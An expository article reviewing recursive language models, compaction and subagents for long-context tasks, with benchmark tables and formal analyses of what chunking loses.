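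The parts of a novel also depend on each other differently from the parts of a program. Programmers try to hide the inner workings of each part from the others, a principle that Huang and colleagues take from a 1972 paper by David Parnas. The checkout works with any price module that returns the right number in the right unit, however it finds that number. A chapter has no such boundary, because readers bring everything they remember from it to the next one. The stopped clock has to be noticeable enough for the solution to seem fair, but not so noticeable that it reveals the murderer. Whether it succeeds depends on the household details around it, the wording of the alibi a hundred thousand tokens later, and what the detective says at the end.

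Essays have a similar problem. The fifth section may rely on a claim that the second has already weakened, even though each section is sound on its own. An outline that lists the claim under both sections won't reveal this, because the claim is weakened by the way the second section is argued. Someone has to read the two sections together to notice it.

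## Recursive language models, 2025 and 2026

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming session instead of having the language model read it directly. The model writes code to inspect the prompt, search it and cut it into pieces, and the code can call language models on those pieces. Zhang first described the method in a blog post in October 2025, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has since made the method a major focus of its research.

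### A prompt stored in a variable

The system starts a Python session, stores the user's prompt in a variable and adds a function that sends any text to a language model. The root model, which directs the session, receives only a short description of the prompt: its length, its first few lines and instructions for reading parts of it. The system then repeats three steps:

code = M(history)

(variables, output) = Run(variables, code)

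history = history + code + Description(output)

The root model, M, writes code. The session runs the code, updates the variables, and returns the length and beginning of the printed output to M. The loop ends when the code sets a variable called Final, whose value becomes the answer.

These short descriptions keep the root model's context small. If each turn adds c tokens and the context window holds K, the root model has at most K / c turns. GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens would allow 136 turns if each added 2,000 tokens, but the code from a single turn can start thousands of calls. The answer can also be longer than the window, because the code can join many results in Final without the root model writing them out.

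A setting called recursion depth controls how far the calls can nest. At depth 0, the root model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, its code can call ordinary models. At depth 2 or 3, the called models get programming sessions of their own and can call further models.

For the country-house mystery, the root model might print the last few pages, read that the clock exposed the nephew, and search the variable for the word "clock". The search would find both the housekeeper's scene and the alibi, and one call could then read them together. If the scene mentioned only "the chimes in the hall", this search would miss it, but the root model could write a loop that uses a call to check each chunk for anyone interfering with a clock. Either way, the root model, like a lead agent, must first identify the clock as something that needs explaining.

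### Compaction and subagents

Most agents deal with a full context by compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary. The compaction agent that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison adds documents to its context until the context is full, summarizes them and moves on to the next ones. It splits any document too long for the window and compacts it piece by piece. This is similar to incremental updating, except that the agent rewrites its summary when the window fills rather than after every chunk.

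Zhang and colleagues object that compaction rests on the assumption that an agent can safely forget some early details. This is reasonable when the agent is looking for a few facts among many irrelevant pages, but not when nearly every line affects the answer.

Subagents avoid some of this loss, but a lead agent that calls them one at a time has to write out each request. Suppose a text contains 3,000 questions and the task is to sort them into categories. A lead agent would run out of room long before it had written 3,000 requests, so it would have to give each subagent a large batch. A recursive language model can write a loop:

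```
labels = []
for question in questions:
    labels.append(ask_model("Which category? " + question))
```

These three lines start 3,000 calls, and neither the requests nor the replies pass through the root model's context. Bad replies therefore go undetected unless the root model prints some of them or writes code to check them.

Compaction and recursion can also be combined. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, August 2026) announced a programming agent of the same name that still compacts its main context but saves the full history. The agent can read that history from code, so it can recover a detail that a summary dropped if it searches the history. With Claude Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 95.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, above the reported baseline for human experts. The agent can also rewrite its own prompts and memory, so the score is weak evidence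 about recursion alone.

### How the work grows with the text

Zhang and colleagues chose their test tasks by how the amount of work grows with the length of the input. In the simplest task, the model has to find one phrase in unrelated text. The phrase stays the same size as the text grows, so the work of understanding it is constant. Each BrowseComp-Plus question also needs only a few documents, though the model has to combine them and is given 1,000 documents containing 6 to 11 million tokens in total. The code questions, from the LongBench-v2 benchmark, likewise depend on a fixed number of files.

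In OOLONG, the work grows linearly with the length of the input. The input is a long list of short questions, such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?", and each belongs to a category, such as "entity" or "abbreviation". A typical task is to decide whether one category is more common than another. The list doesn't include the categories, so the model has to classify every question.

Zhang and colleagues made OOLONG-Pairs from the same data. Each task is to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. A list of n entries has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 entries, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs to consider.

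The table shows the results with GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the called model:

| System | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
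| Recursive, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scores low in the first two columns partly because of inputs that exceed its context window. For these tasks, keeping the text outside the model's context matters more than recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary programming agent, beat every recursive version on BrowseComp-Plus when it could search the documents in a file.

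OOLONG is a better test of the calls, because its 131,000 tokens fit into GPT-5's window. Without calls to other models, the recursive system guessed the categories from keywords and scored below GPT-5 alone. With calls, it scored 12 points above GPT-5 alone, even though the model it called was weaker. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so 12 points are about six tasks. The average cost per task rose from 14 to 43 cents.

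The input on OOLONG-Pairs is only 32,000 tokens, so a full context window can't explain GPT-5's score of 0.1. One obstacle is that the answer is a list of pairs, which can be extremely long. A program can generate the list with a loop, while a model has to write out every pair. At depth 0, where the system had code but no sub-calls, it achieved about three quarters of the gain from 0.1 to 58.0. The sub-calls don't have to check every pair either. If the condition depends on the two entries' categories, models need to label each entry only once, and the code can compare the labels.

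The compaction agent was at a disadvantage in these tests because Zhang and colleagues, to save money, had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write its summaries. They mention no such substitution for their other model, Qwen3-Coder, and the gap was narrower with that model. The recursive version at depth 1 scored 44.7 on BrowseComp-Plus and 48.0 on OOLONG, compared with 38.0 and 44.1 for compaction.

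### Cases where recursion hurt

Qwen3-Coder, a large model with downloadable weights, got much less out of recursion than GPT-5:

| Qwen3-Coder | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
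| Recursive, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On code questions, the version that couldn't call other models did best, scoring 66 against 56 at depth 1. A plausible reason is that programs refer to things by exact names, so a text search finds every use of a function. A called model that sees only part of the code may also add mistakes. Going beyond depth 1 helped only on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made far more often than GPT-5. At greater depth, the called models also write code, so more programs can fail and spoil the answer. Without an extra warning in its instructions, Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

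Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, independently repeated part of the experiment with two other models:

| System | Find a phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | Find a phrase, Kimi K2 | OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang found that DeepSeek alone had worked out the answers but scored 0.0 because it wrote long explanations instead of the short format that the scoring program expected. Its rise to 42.1 with recursion therefore doesn't show that recursion made it better at finding the answers. The recursive versions also lost points for formatting. Kimi K2, for example, sometimes returned the line of code that would print its answer. Among the more serious failures, DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked to find the "magic numbers"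 in a text but ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Its average time for finding a phrase rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

Wang ran each of 20 samples per condition only once, too few to make small differences meaningful. Kimi K2's drop from 86.6 to 60.0 on OOLONG is harder to attribute to chance. Wang's inputs had between 1,000 and 65,000 tokens, much shorter than the 131,000 in the original table, and a model that can handle a text of that length whole may gain little from splitting it. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage over GPT-5 only for inputs above about 16,000 tokens.

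### The importance of the plan

A recursive language model decides how to divide the work, whereas in the book summaries a program cut the text at fixed lengths. The recursive model's results therefore depend on how well it plans. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's performance on OOLONG depended strongly on its first attempt at dividing the task. Adding worked examples to its instructions helped a lot, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks.

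The effect was larger on LongCoT-mini, a set of about 500 problems that require long reasoning but not long texts. Each problem links several smaller ones, and some of the smaller ones need answers from others. Models can often solve the parts separately but not the whole. The table gives the percentage that GPT-5.2 solved:

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
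|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The recursive version did better overall but much worse in mathematics and computer science. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, read the records to find out why. In most of the failures, the root model tried to solve a part by brute force, testing possibilities until the session timed out or crashed. At other times it gave the parts to called models but rarely checked their answers.

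Zhang and Khattab asked Claude Code to read the records and write hints. The hints included a description of how the parts of a problem depend on each other, a made-up example and a warning against brute force. With these hints, the recursive version beat GPT-5.2 alone in all five subjects. They also tried similar hints on GPT-5.2 alone, and revised them more often, but these generally lowered its scores.

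The result shows that a poor plan can lower the score by more than recursion raises it, but 65.6 overstates how well the method would do on new problems, because Claude Code wrote its hints from attempts at the same benchmark. Chess and logic also account for four fifths of the gain over GPT-5.2 alone, and the LongCoT paper notes that access to code inflates those two scores, since a program can search through chess moves or logical possibilities. A fairer comparison would give GPT-5.2 a code tool but not the ability to call other models.

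LongCoT had also tested recursion and drew a broader conclusion, that "context decomposition is different from task decomposition". It argues that cutting up a text is fairly easy, but that keeping track of a network of dependent steps is much harder. Zhang and Khattab answer that code can describe such a network as easily as it can describe a loop over chunks. Raymond Weitekamp had meanwhile run an independent test of a recursive version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its overall score rose from 13.0 to 45.4 percent, but it solved only 6.3 percent of the mathematics problems and 4.0 percent of those in computer science. The hints show that GPT-5.2 can carry out a suitable plan in these subjects, but not whether it could have found one without help.

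### Are models badly managed?

*The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, April 2026) argues more generally that leading models already have most of the abilities they need for much longer tasks, and that poor use of individual calls holds them back. People design most systems that divide work among models, and each design tends to suit only one kind of task. Zhang, Li and Khattab expect the next large advance to come from models that learn to divide tasks themselves. Zhang had already predicted in a February essay, *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026), that the language models people use will be what are now called scaffolds, meaning a model together with the program that manages its calls.

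The hypothesis resembles the assumption behind iterated amplification, that several copies of a system can do what one copy can't. Here, though, the model also divides the question, which is a person's job in iterated amplification. The equal-budget tests of agent teams don't support the hypothesis, since dividing the work brought no gain on most tasks. Its supporters can reply that researchers designed those teams, which is the practice the supporters criticize. But they could give the same reply after any failure, so the hypothesis is hard to refute until someone specifies in advance which tasks a well-managed model should be able to do.

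Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model's work, and its scores on their four tasks rose by a median of 28.3 percent. They trained it mainly to act as the root model, because the models it calls do ordinary work that needs no special training.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied how far such training carries over. A harness is the program around a model that determines what each call receives. They argue that the method works because the harness can turn even a task unlike anything in training into calls that each look familiar. For example, labeling one short question is the same job whether the list has 100 entries or 10,000, and the loop through the list is also the same.

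The researchers used reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested the models on versions 2 to 64 times as long. For OOLONG, they trained on lists of 32,000 tokens and tested on lists of 256,000. As the recursive system improved on the short versions, it improved about as much on the long ones. The model alone often learned the short versions faster but gained less on the long ones. A system that could write code but not call models also did well on tasks that a program can solve entirely, such as following links through a graph. It did not do well on OOLONG. Learning also carried over between subjects, for example from sorting questions to identifying spam.

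Hurley (2026) reports in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced both results for OOLONG with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that hiding everything outside the current subtask helps mainly on inputs unlike those in training. But a model trained on short tasks may learn to pass the entire problem to a single call, which stops working when the text gets too long, as shashikant86 reports in *RLM Code*, citing an earlier post on the research.

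The benefits were smaller when the new tasks needed a different kind of plan. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of a recursive Qwen3.8-27B only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 study a separate part of each benchmark and work out a program that could solve its tasks. Opus then wrote artificial tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these, the called models were fake and returned prepared answers, so that training could concentrate on the root model. Training on about 9,500 records of successful work produced RLM-27B:

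| Qwen3.8-27B | Average of eight benchmarks | OOLONG, game transcripts | Expert long-form writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30.5 | 20.7 | 58.2 |
| Recursive, untrained | 46.1 | 33.3 | 53.1 |
| Recursive, trained on short tasks | 48.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 |
| Recursive, trained on artificial tasks (RLM-27B) | 58.5 | 43.2 | 71.2 |

RLM-27B called other models in 97 percent of its attempts, compared with 43 percent before training, and needed about a third as many turns. This supports the claim that Qwen3.8-27B had abilities it wasn't using well. But a stronger model had to work out the plans, using examples from each benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can discover good plans by itself.

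The last experiment gave RLM-27B four tasks in a row, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. The researchers chose tasks that it solved 97.5 percent of the time when given separately. If the tasks didn't affect each other, it should have solved all four in at least about 90 percent of runs (0.975⁴). It solved all four in only 55.2 percent, because it worked through them in one session and its context filled with material from earlier tasks. A hint to start a new recursive session for the remaining tasks lowered this to 47.2 percent. After the model was trained to start new sessions, it reached 77.5 percent. The four tasks were unrelated, unlike most chapters of a novel, so a new session lost nothing that the model needed later.

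### When code can combine the parts

Like the syllable count in Goldman and colleagues' example, OOLONG needs the whole text, but a model can judge each entry separately and the program then adds up the results. OOLONG-Pairs is closer to a holistic task in the strict sense because it involves relations among many parts of the text. But the question states the relation, so the root model can write the rule for combining the parts before reading any of them.

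A model can still choose the wrong rule for combining results from chunks. Hurley tested this with two tasks on the same collection of emails: counting the emails with a certain property, and counting the different people who sent them. Adding the counts from all chunks gives the correct answer for the first task. In the second, if Alice and Bob write in one chunk, and Alice, Bob and Carol in the next, adding gives five people instead of three. Hurley suspected that a model trained as a recursive language model would add the counts in both tasks because they look alike. In 13 pairs of tasks, run twice, the trained model made this mistake no more often than the untrained one. The accuracy scores changed so much between the two runs that Hurley called the test inconclusive.

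Even the correct rule for the senders is a short program that keeps one list and ignores repeated names, but there is no such rule for finding a theme in a novel. Suppose the servants in the country house gradually come to resent their employer, but show it only in small ways, such as a slow reply or a cold breakfast. If a reader asks about resentment, the root model can have every chunk searched for signs of it and pass the findings to one call. But if the reader asks what the novel is about, some call has to identify resentment as a possible theme before the chunks can be searched for it.

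Unlike earlier systems that cut up books, a recursive language model can take notes on every chapter, guess the theme from them, and then go back to the original text to test the guess. But if every note leaves out the details that point to the theme, such as a breakfast or a slow reply, the model has no reason to search for them.

The expert long-form writing benchmark in the last table is the closest test to this kind of work. It is one of only two of the eight benchmarks where Qwen3.8-27B did better alone than as an untrained recursive model. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, recursion cut the score from 52.2 to 25.6, and training on the artificial tasks brought it back only to 44.0. The inputs average about 31,000 tokens, so one call can easily read them whole. RLM-27B scored 71.2, well above the 58.2 for single-pass reading, but the single-pass model had no comparable training. The benchmark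 also grades texts against checklists, which measure whether a text contains the right points more than whether it is coherent.

Much practical work can be split into parts whose results a program can combine. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, tested recursive language models on the review of company documents before a merger. One such task can involve 80 million tokens, too many for any model to read in one pass, but reviewers can judge many contracts separately and then list the problems they found. Across seven models, the share of grading criteria met rose by an average of 39.1 percentage points.

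If a text fits into one call, the root model can also give the whole text to a single called model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab told GPT-5 in its instructions that a called model could take about 500,000 characters, so many novels would fit in a single call. The root model would then only have to recognize that a question requires one model to read the whole text. Current benchmarks hardly test that decision, since nearly all of them reward splitting the text.

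## Two formal accounts of what splitting loses, 2025 and 2026

A recursive language model that can either split a text or pass it whole to one call needs a way to determine which will lose less. Two groups of researchers have studied this formally. In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ways a chunked system loses points. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) ask what a model with a limited context could compute by calling itself if every call were correct.

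### Dividing up the loss

Xu and colleagues analyze a simple form of map-reduce, in which the workers' outputs have a fixed format, such as a short summary, and a merging call combines them. The system's fidelity is its score divided by the score of an ideal answer, and it is the product of three ratios of scores:

task fidelity = ideal merge of ideal outputs / ideal answer

aggregator fidelity = actual merge of ideal outputs / ideal merge of ideal outputs

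model fidelity = actual merge of actual outputs / actual merge of ideal outputs

Suppose an ideal answer scores 100. If the workers wrote the best outputs that the format allows, a perfect merge would score 90, because the format leaves no room for some of the necessary information. The real merging call scores 72 on those same outputs and 68.4 on the outputs the workers actually wrote. Dividing each score by the one before it gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

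Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

system loss = task loss + aggregator loss + model loss

In the example, using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051, or about 0.380. The merging call accounts for more than half of it, so it is the part to improve first. A perfect merging call would still leave the task fidelity at 0.9.

The equation holds for any system because the intermediate scores cancel out, so it predicts nothing by itself. It can also attribute a loss to the wrong part of the system. A merging call may handle perfect outputs well but make mistakes when two workers' outputs contradict each other. The formula counts those mistakes as model loss, because it measures aggregator fidelity only on ideal outputs.

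The stopped clock in the country-house mystery also shows that it is hard to decide what an ideal output is. Someone who knew the ending would mention the clock even in a short summary of the first chunk, so by that standard the worker made a mistake by leaving it out. But someone who had read only the first chunk would have no reason to mention it. Xu and colleagues describe task loss as the result of dependencies between chunks that no call can handle by reading its own chunk, which fits the second standard. On this view, leaving out the clock is a task loss, which a better worker model would not prevent.

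### The length at which chunking wins

Xu and colleagues also argue that beyond some length, a chunked system always beats a single model that reads everything, even if the single model is stronger. Let T be the length of the text and C the chunk size, so that there are T / C chunks. If each chunk adds a loss of at most b, the workers' total loss is at most bT / C. If the losses from the format and the merging also grow no faster than the text, then for some constant c

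chunked loss ≤ c × T

They assume that the single model's loss grows faster than the text, so that loss / T increases without limit. Beyond some length, loss / T must exceed c, and the single model then loses more than splitting does.

In a made-up example, let t be the length in units of 10,000 tokens, and suppose the single model's loss is 0.01t² and the chunked system's is 0.05t:

| Length in tokens | Single model's loss | Chunked loss | Single model's fidelity | Chunked fidelity |
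|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 50,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 200,000 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The chunked system outperforms the other system above 50,000 tokens, but the fidelity of both keeps falling as the text gets longer. At a million tokens, the chunked system's fidelity would be below 0.01, so it can outperform the other system and still do badly.

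The result depends on both assumptions. If the single model's loss were 0.03t, growing in proportion to the text's length, the single model would do better than the chunked system at every length. In some tasks, the growth that Xu and colleagues assume also can't continue indefinitely. On a question with four options, guessing gets 25 percent right, so the loss never needs to exceed −log 0.25, or about 1.4, however long the text is. The assumption about the chunked system excludes the hardest cases. The proof requires that the loss from splitting neither start large nor grow quickly as the text gets longer, but it may do either when a task depends on relations among many chunks.

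Their measurements support faster-than-proportional growth in loss for some models. The researchers had models look up the value for a key, and find the number at a given rank, such as the largest or second largest, in a random list. When the input doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's lookup accuracy fell from 86 to 60 percent, multiplying its loss by 3.4, and its loss on the number task grew by a factor of 2.2. GPT-4o made no lookup mistakes at any length. Its accuracy on the number task fell from 54 to 33 percent, multiplying its loss by only 1.8, but after subtracting the loss on short lists, the remainder more than tripled.

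These models are all from 2024. In the 2026 PARSER experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only about 3 points of accuracy as the text became 128 times as long, so by the same measure its loss grew by about a fifth. For such a model, chunking may become more accurate only at lengths far beyond its context window, at least on questions that depend on two short passages.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

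The main experiment used six tasks, each with an input of 128,000 tokens, and seven chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for reading the whole text, for the smallest chunks and for whichever size worked best:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, whole | 1,000-token chunks | Best size | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | 1,000-token chunks | Best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 60 | 99 | 100 | 15 | 99 | 100 |
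| Find a ranked number | 11 | 49 | 55 | 9 | 47 | 57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 22 | 42 | 56 | 44 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 33 | 48 | 23 | 15 | 46 |
| Summarize | 13 | 8 | 15 | 19 | 16 | 28 |
| Identify a character in dialogue | 19 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 4 | 17 |

With the best chunk size, both models did better than with the whole text on every task except identifying a character. On the number task, both also beat GPT-4o, which scored 33 on the whole list. But choosing the best of seven sizes after the fact favors chunking. With 1,000-token chunks, Llama did worse than with the whole text on four of the six tasks. Xu and colleagues found that testing each size on five documents was usually enough to find one that worked nearly as well as the best.

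In the character task, the models read a script with one character's name hidden and had to identify that character from clues in conversations throughout the script. Llama's score fell from 17 with two large chunks to 4 with the smallest chunks, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of high task loss. Overlapping neighboring chunks by 1,000 tokens did not help, probably because the clues were much farther apart than that.

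They looked at how scores changed with chunk size and how much the chunked results differed from the same model's results on the whole text, because measuring task loss directly would have required ideal outputs and an ideal merging call. Neither comparison shows whether the workers' outputs lacked the necessary information or the merging call failed to use it.

In *LLM×MapReduce*, workers returned structured answers, and splitting doubled Qwen2-72B's score on a version of the character task. This suggests that the format of the workers' answers matters, though it may not explain the whole difference, since the models and inputs also varied. Still, a poor result with one format doesn't show that a task can't be split well.

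### Two ways to find the second-smallest number

The number task shows exactly how the format can decide the outcome. Suppose three workers hold these lists:

- A: 2, 4, 14
- B: 3, 9, 10
- C: 11, 12, 16

The second-smallest number overall is 3. If each worker answers the question it was given by returning the second-smallest number in its own list, the merging call receives 4, 9 and 12. No merging call could recover the answer from these, because 3 isn't among them. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the merging call receives 2, 4, 3, 9, 11 and 12, and can pick the second smallest.

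This always works because if a number isn't among the two smallest in its own list, that list has at least two smaller numbers, so it can't be the second smallest overall. Both versions use the same lists, chunks and models, but their task fidelity differs completely.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a planner (another model call) made this change. It received the original question and wrote new instructions for the workers and the merging call. These instructions generally gave better results than passing on the question, but a planner can also add to the loss. For a multiple-choice question about what people wear to a graduation, its instructions had each worker concentrate on one of the four options, so evidence for the other three in that worker's chunk could go missing.

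### A median takes more than one message

Finding the tenth-smallest number this way requires each worker to return its ten smallest numbers. Finding the median, which has as many numbers below it as above it, would require each worker to return most or all of its list, so the merging call would again have nearly the whole input in its context.

Shorter messages won't do if each worker can send only one. Take two workers with three numbers each, and count the third smallest of the six as the median. If the first worker has 2, 4 and 14, any of its numbers could turn out to be the answer:

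| Second worker's list | Median of all six |
|---|---|
| 15, 15, 16 | 14 |
| 1, 15, 16 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 16 | 2 |

The first worker doesn't see the second worker's list, so its message must contain enough information to recover all three numbers in its own list. If it sent the same message for two different lists, some list held by the second worker would give the two cases different medians, and the merging call would get at least one of them wrong. The same argument works for lists of any length, so a message of fixed size fails once the lists are long enough.

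If workers can send further messages, this obstacle disappears. Chen and Dumitrescu (2020), in *Multiparty Selection*, describe a method that they credit to M. Karchmer. Two parties repeatedly halve the range in which the median can lie by counting how many of their numbers fall below a threshold. A coordinator can do the same with any number of workers. With the lists A, B and C, whose numbers all lie between 1 and 16, it looks for the fifth smallest of nine:

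| "How many of your numbers are at most …?" | A | B | C | Total | Where the median must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 or 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The median is 10, and the coordinator found it without receiving any numbers from the lists. For values up to a million, twenty questions are enough. With 100 chunks that means 2,000 short replies, so the method replaces a long message with many calls. Chen and Dumitrescu show that workers can find an approximate median, a number in the middle 2 percent, with less communication, provided that all the numbers are different and fill a fixed share of the range.

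Some repetition is unavoidable if messages are short. Beame, Liew and Pătraşcu (2015), in *Finding the Median (Obliviously) with Bounded Space*, consider two parties who take turns sending messages of at most m bits about a list of n numbers. Even to find out whether the median is odd or even, with a limited error rate, the number of messages t must satisfy

t ≥ log log_m n − c

for some constant c. This minimum grows extremely slowly, so it has little practical weight, but the reason behind it is instructive. The proof hides the median in one of many small subproblems. The first sender doesn't know which one matters, and a short message has room for almost nothing about each. The call that summarizes the opening of the mystery is in a similar position.

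### How much communication different tasks need

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out such requirements for three kinds of problem. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents and count the messages and the time, measured in successive steps:

| Problem | Messages needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
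| Find the value for a key | a fixed number | fixed |
| Track a state through a series of changes | in proportion to w | about N / w + log w |
| Follow a chain of k facts | in proportion to k | about k |

A simple case of tracking a state is determining whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. Each agent can work this out for its own part, and pairs of agents can then combine their results, so more agents finish sooner. When a question requires following a chain of facts, such as the two-fact chain in the question about Shirley Temple's government position, adding agents lets the system handle more text but doesn't shorten the chain.

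Dividing the work does not reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor in any of these problems, because one agent could always imitate the others in turn. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also point out that using many workers and one manager moves the problem of a long input to the manager, which must read all the replies. They suggest combining results in stages, which resembles hierarchical merging.

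The experiments used Llama 3 models. On chains of facts, asking one question per round generally did better than having agents vote, and its advantage grew with the length of the chain. Voting sometimes did better on the shortest chains, of four facts, probably because each extra round is another chance for a mistake, so communicating more adds some errors in real systems even when the task requires it.

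These results show that task loss depends on the format and the number of rounds as well as the task. When Xu and colleagues compute it for one message per chunk, finding an exact median seems hard to split, but a coordinator that can ask short questions can split it perfectly. It can work out what to ask from the definition of a median before reading any of the numbers, just as it could from the questions in OOLONG-Pairs. Nothing comparable exists for a theme spread thinly through a novel.

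### What a small context can compute

Yang, Srebro and Li study long reasoning rather than long texts. In their recursive model, a language model can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context. When the subtask is finished, the system discards that context and adds only the answer to the context that made the call. Contexts waiting for an answer are stored outside the model's input. Local space is the length of the longest context, so it excludes the storage for waiting contexts, which can be enormous.

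Let n be the length of the problem and S(n) the local space, which must be at least n. The main theorem is that a recursive model can solve any problem that an ordinary computation solves in up to

exp(O(S(n)))

steps. Here O(S(n)) means at most some constant times S(n), so the number of steps can grow exponentially with the context. Other ways of using a context of the same size are weaker:

| Use of the context | Problems it can solve |
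|---|---|
| One growing record of the reasoning | those that take about S(n) steps, and none that take much more than S(n)² |
| Summarizing earlier reasoning when the context fills | those that need about S(n) units of memory |
| Calling itself to a fixed depth | at least those that need about S(n) units of memory, with the same upper limit as summarizing |
| Calling itself to any depth | those that take up to exp(O(S(n))) steps |

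Yang and colleagues also prove that no more elaborate controller can do better with the same local space, as long as its tools are not more powerful. The claim that recursion to any depth beats summarizing depends on a widely held belief in complexity theory that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved with a moderate amount of memory.

### Why the theorem is true

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any program. It has a tape of cells with one symbol each, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. At each step, the rule for the machine's current state and the symbol under the head determines what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next.

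The recursive model simulates the machine by answering questions about single steps, such as "What state was the machine in at step 500?", whereas a normal simulation would keep the entire tape in memory. To answer that question, the model calls itself to find the state and the symbol under the head at step 499, then looks up the rule. To find what cell 7 contains at step 500, it calls itself to find where the head was at step 499. If the head was at cell 7, the rule gives the symbol written there. Otherwise the cell hasn't changed, so the model calls itself to find what the cell contained at step 499. These calls eventually reach step 0, where the tape contains only the input.

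Each call therefore needs only the input, a step number, perhaps a cell number and a few short answers. Forty binary digits are enough to count a trillion steps, so each call in a trillion-step computation needs a context only slightly longer than the input. In general, a context with room for S extra digits can refer to any of 2^S steps, which explains the exponential in the theorem.

No call in this proof holds more than a tiny part of the computation, and none contains a plan or summary of it. This is a strong argument against the idea that some single step must always grasp a whole problem. But every call contains the whole input, and Yang and colleagues note that recursion can't make a context shorter than the text a call has to read. If a text is too long for the window, the system also needs a way to fetch the right passages, such as the searchable program variable in a recursive language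 model. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much of a novel any one call has to read.

### What the theorem leaves out

The proof starts with a program that already solves the problem and builds that program's table of rules into the model. It shows that a way of dividing the work exists, but not how to find one. The division also follows the program's steps, which may be unrelated to how a person would break up the problem. A model that had a correct program would usually do better to run it than to imitate it one call at a time.

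The number of calls can also grow very quickly, because the model repeatedly works out the same answers. The proof's upper limit on calls quadruples with each step of the original program, so a 20-step program could need about a trillion. Saving each answer the first time avoids the repetition, but the basic recursive model doesn't include this. For a long computation, the saved answers would form a huge external record, and the chain of calls waiting for each other could still be as long as the program.

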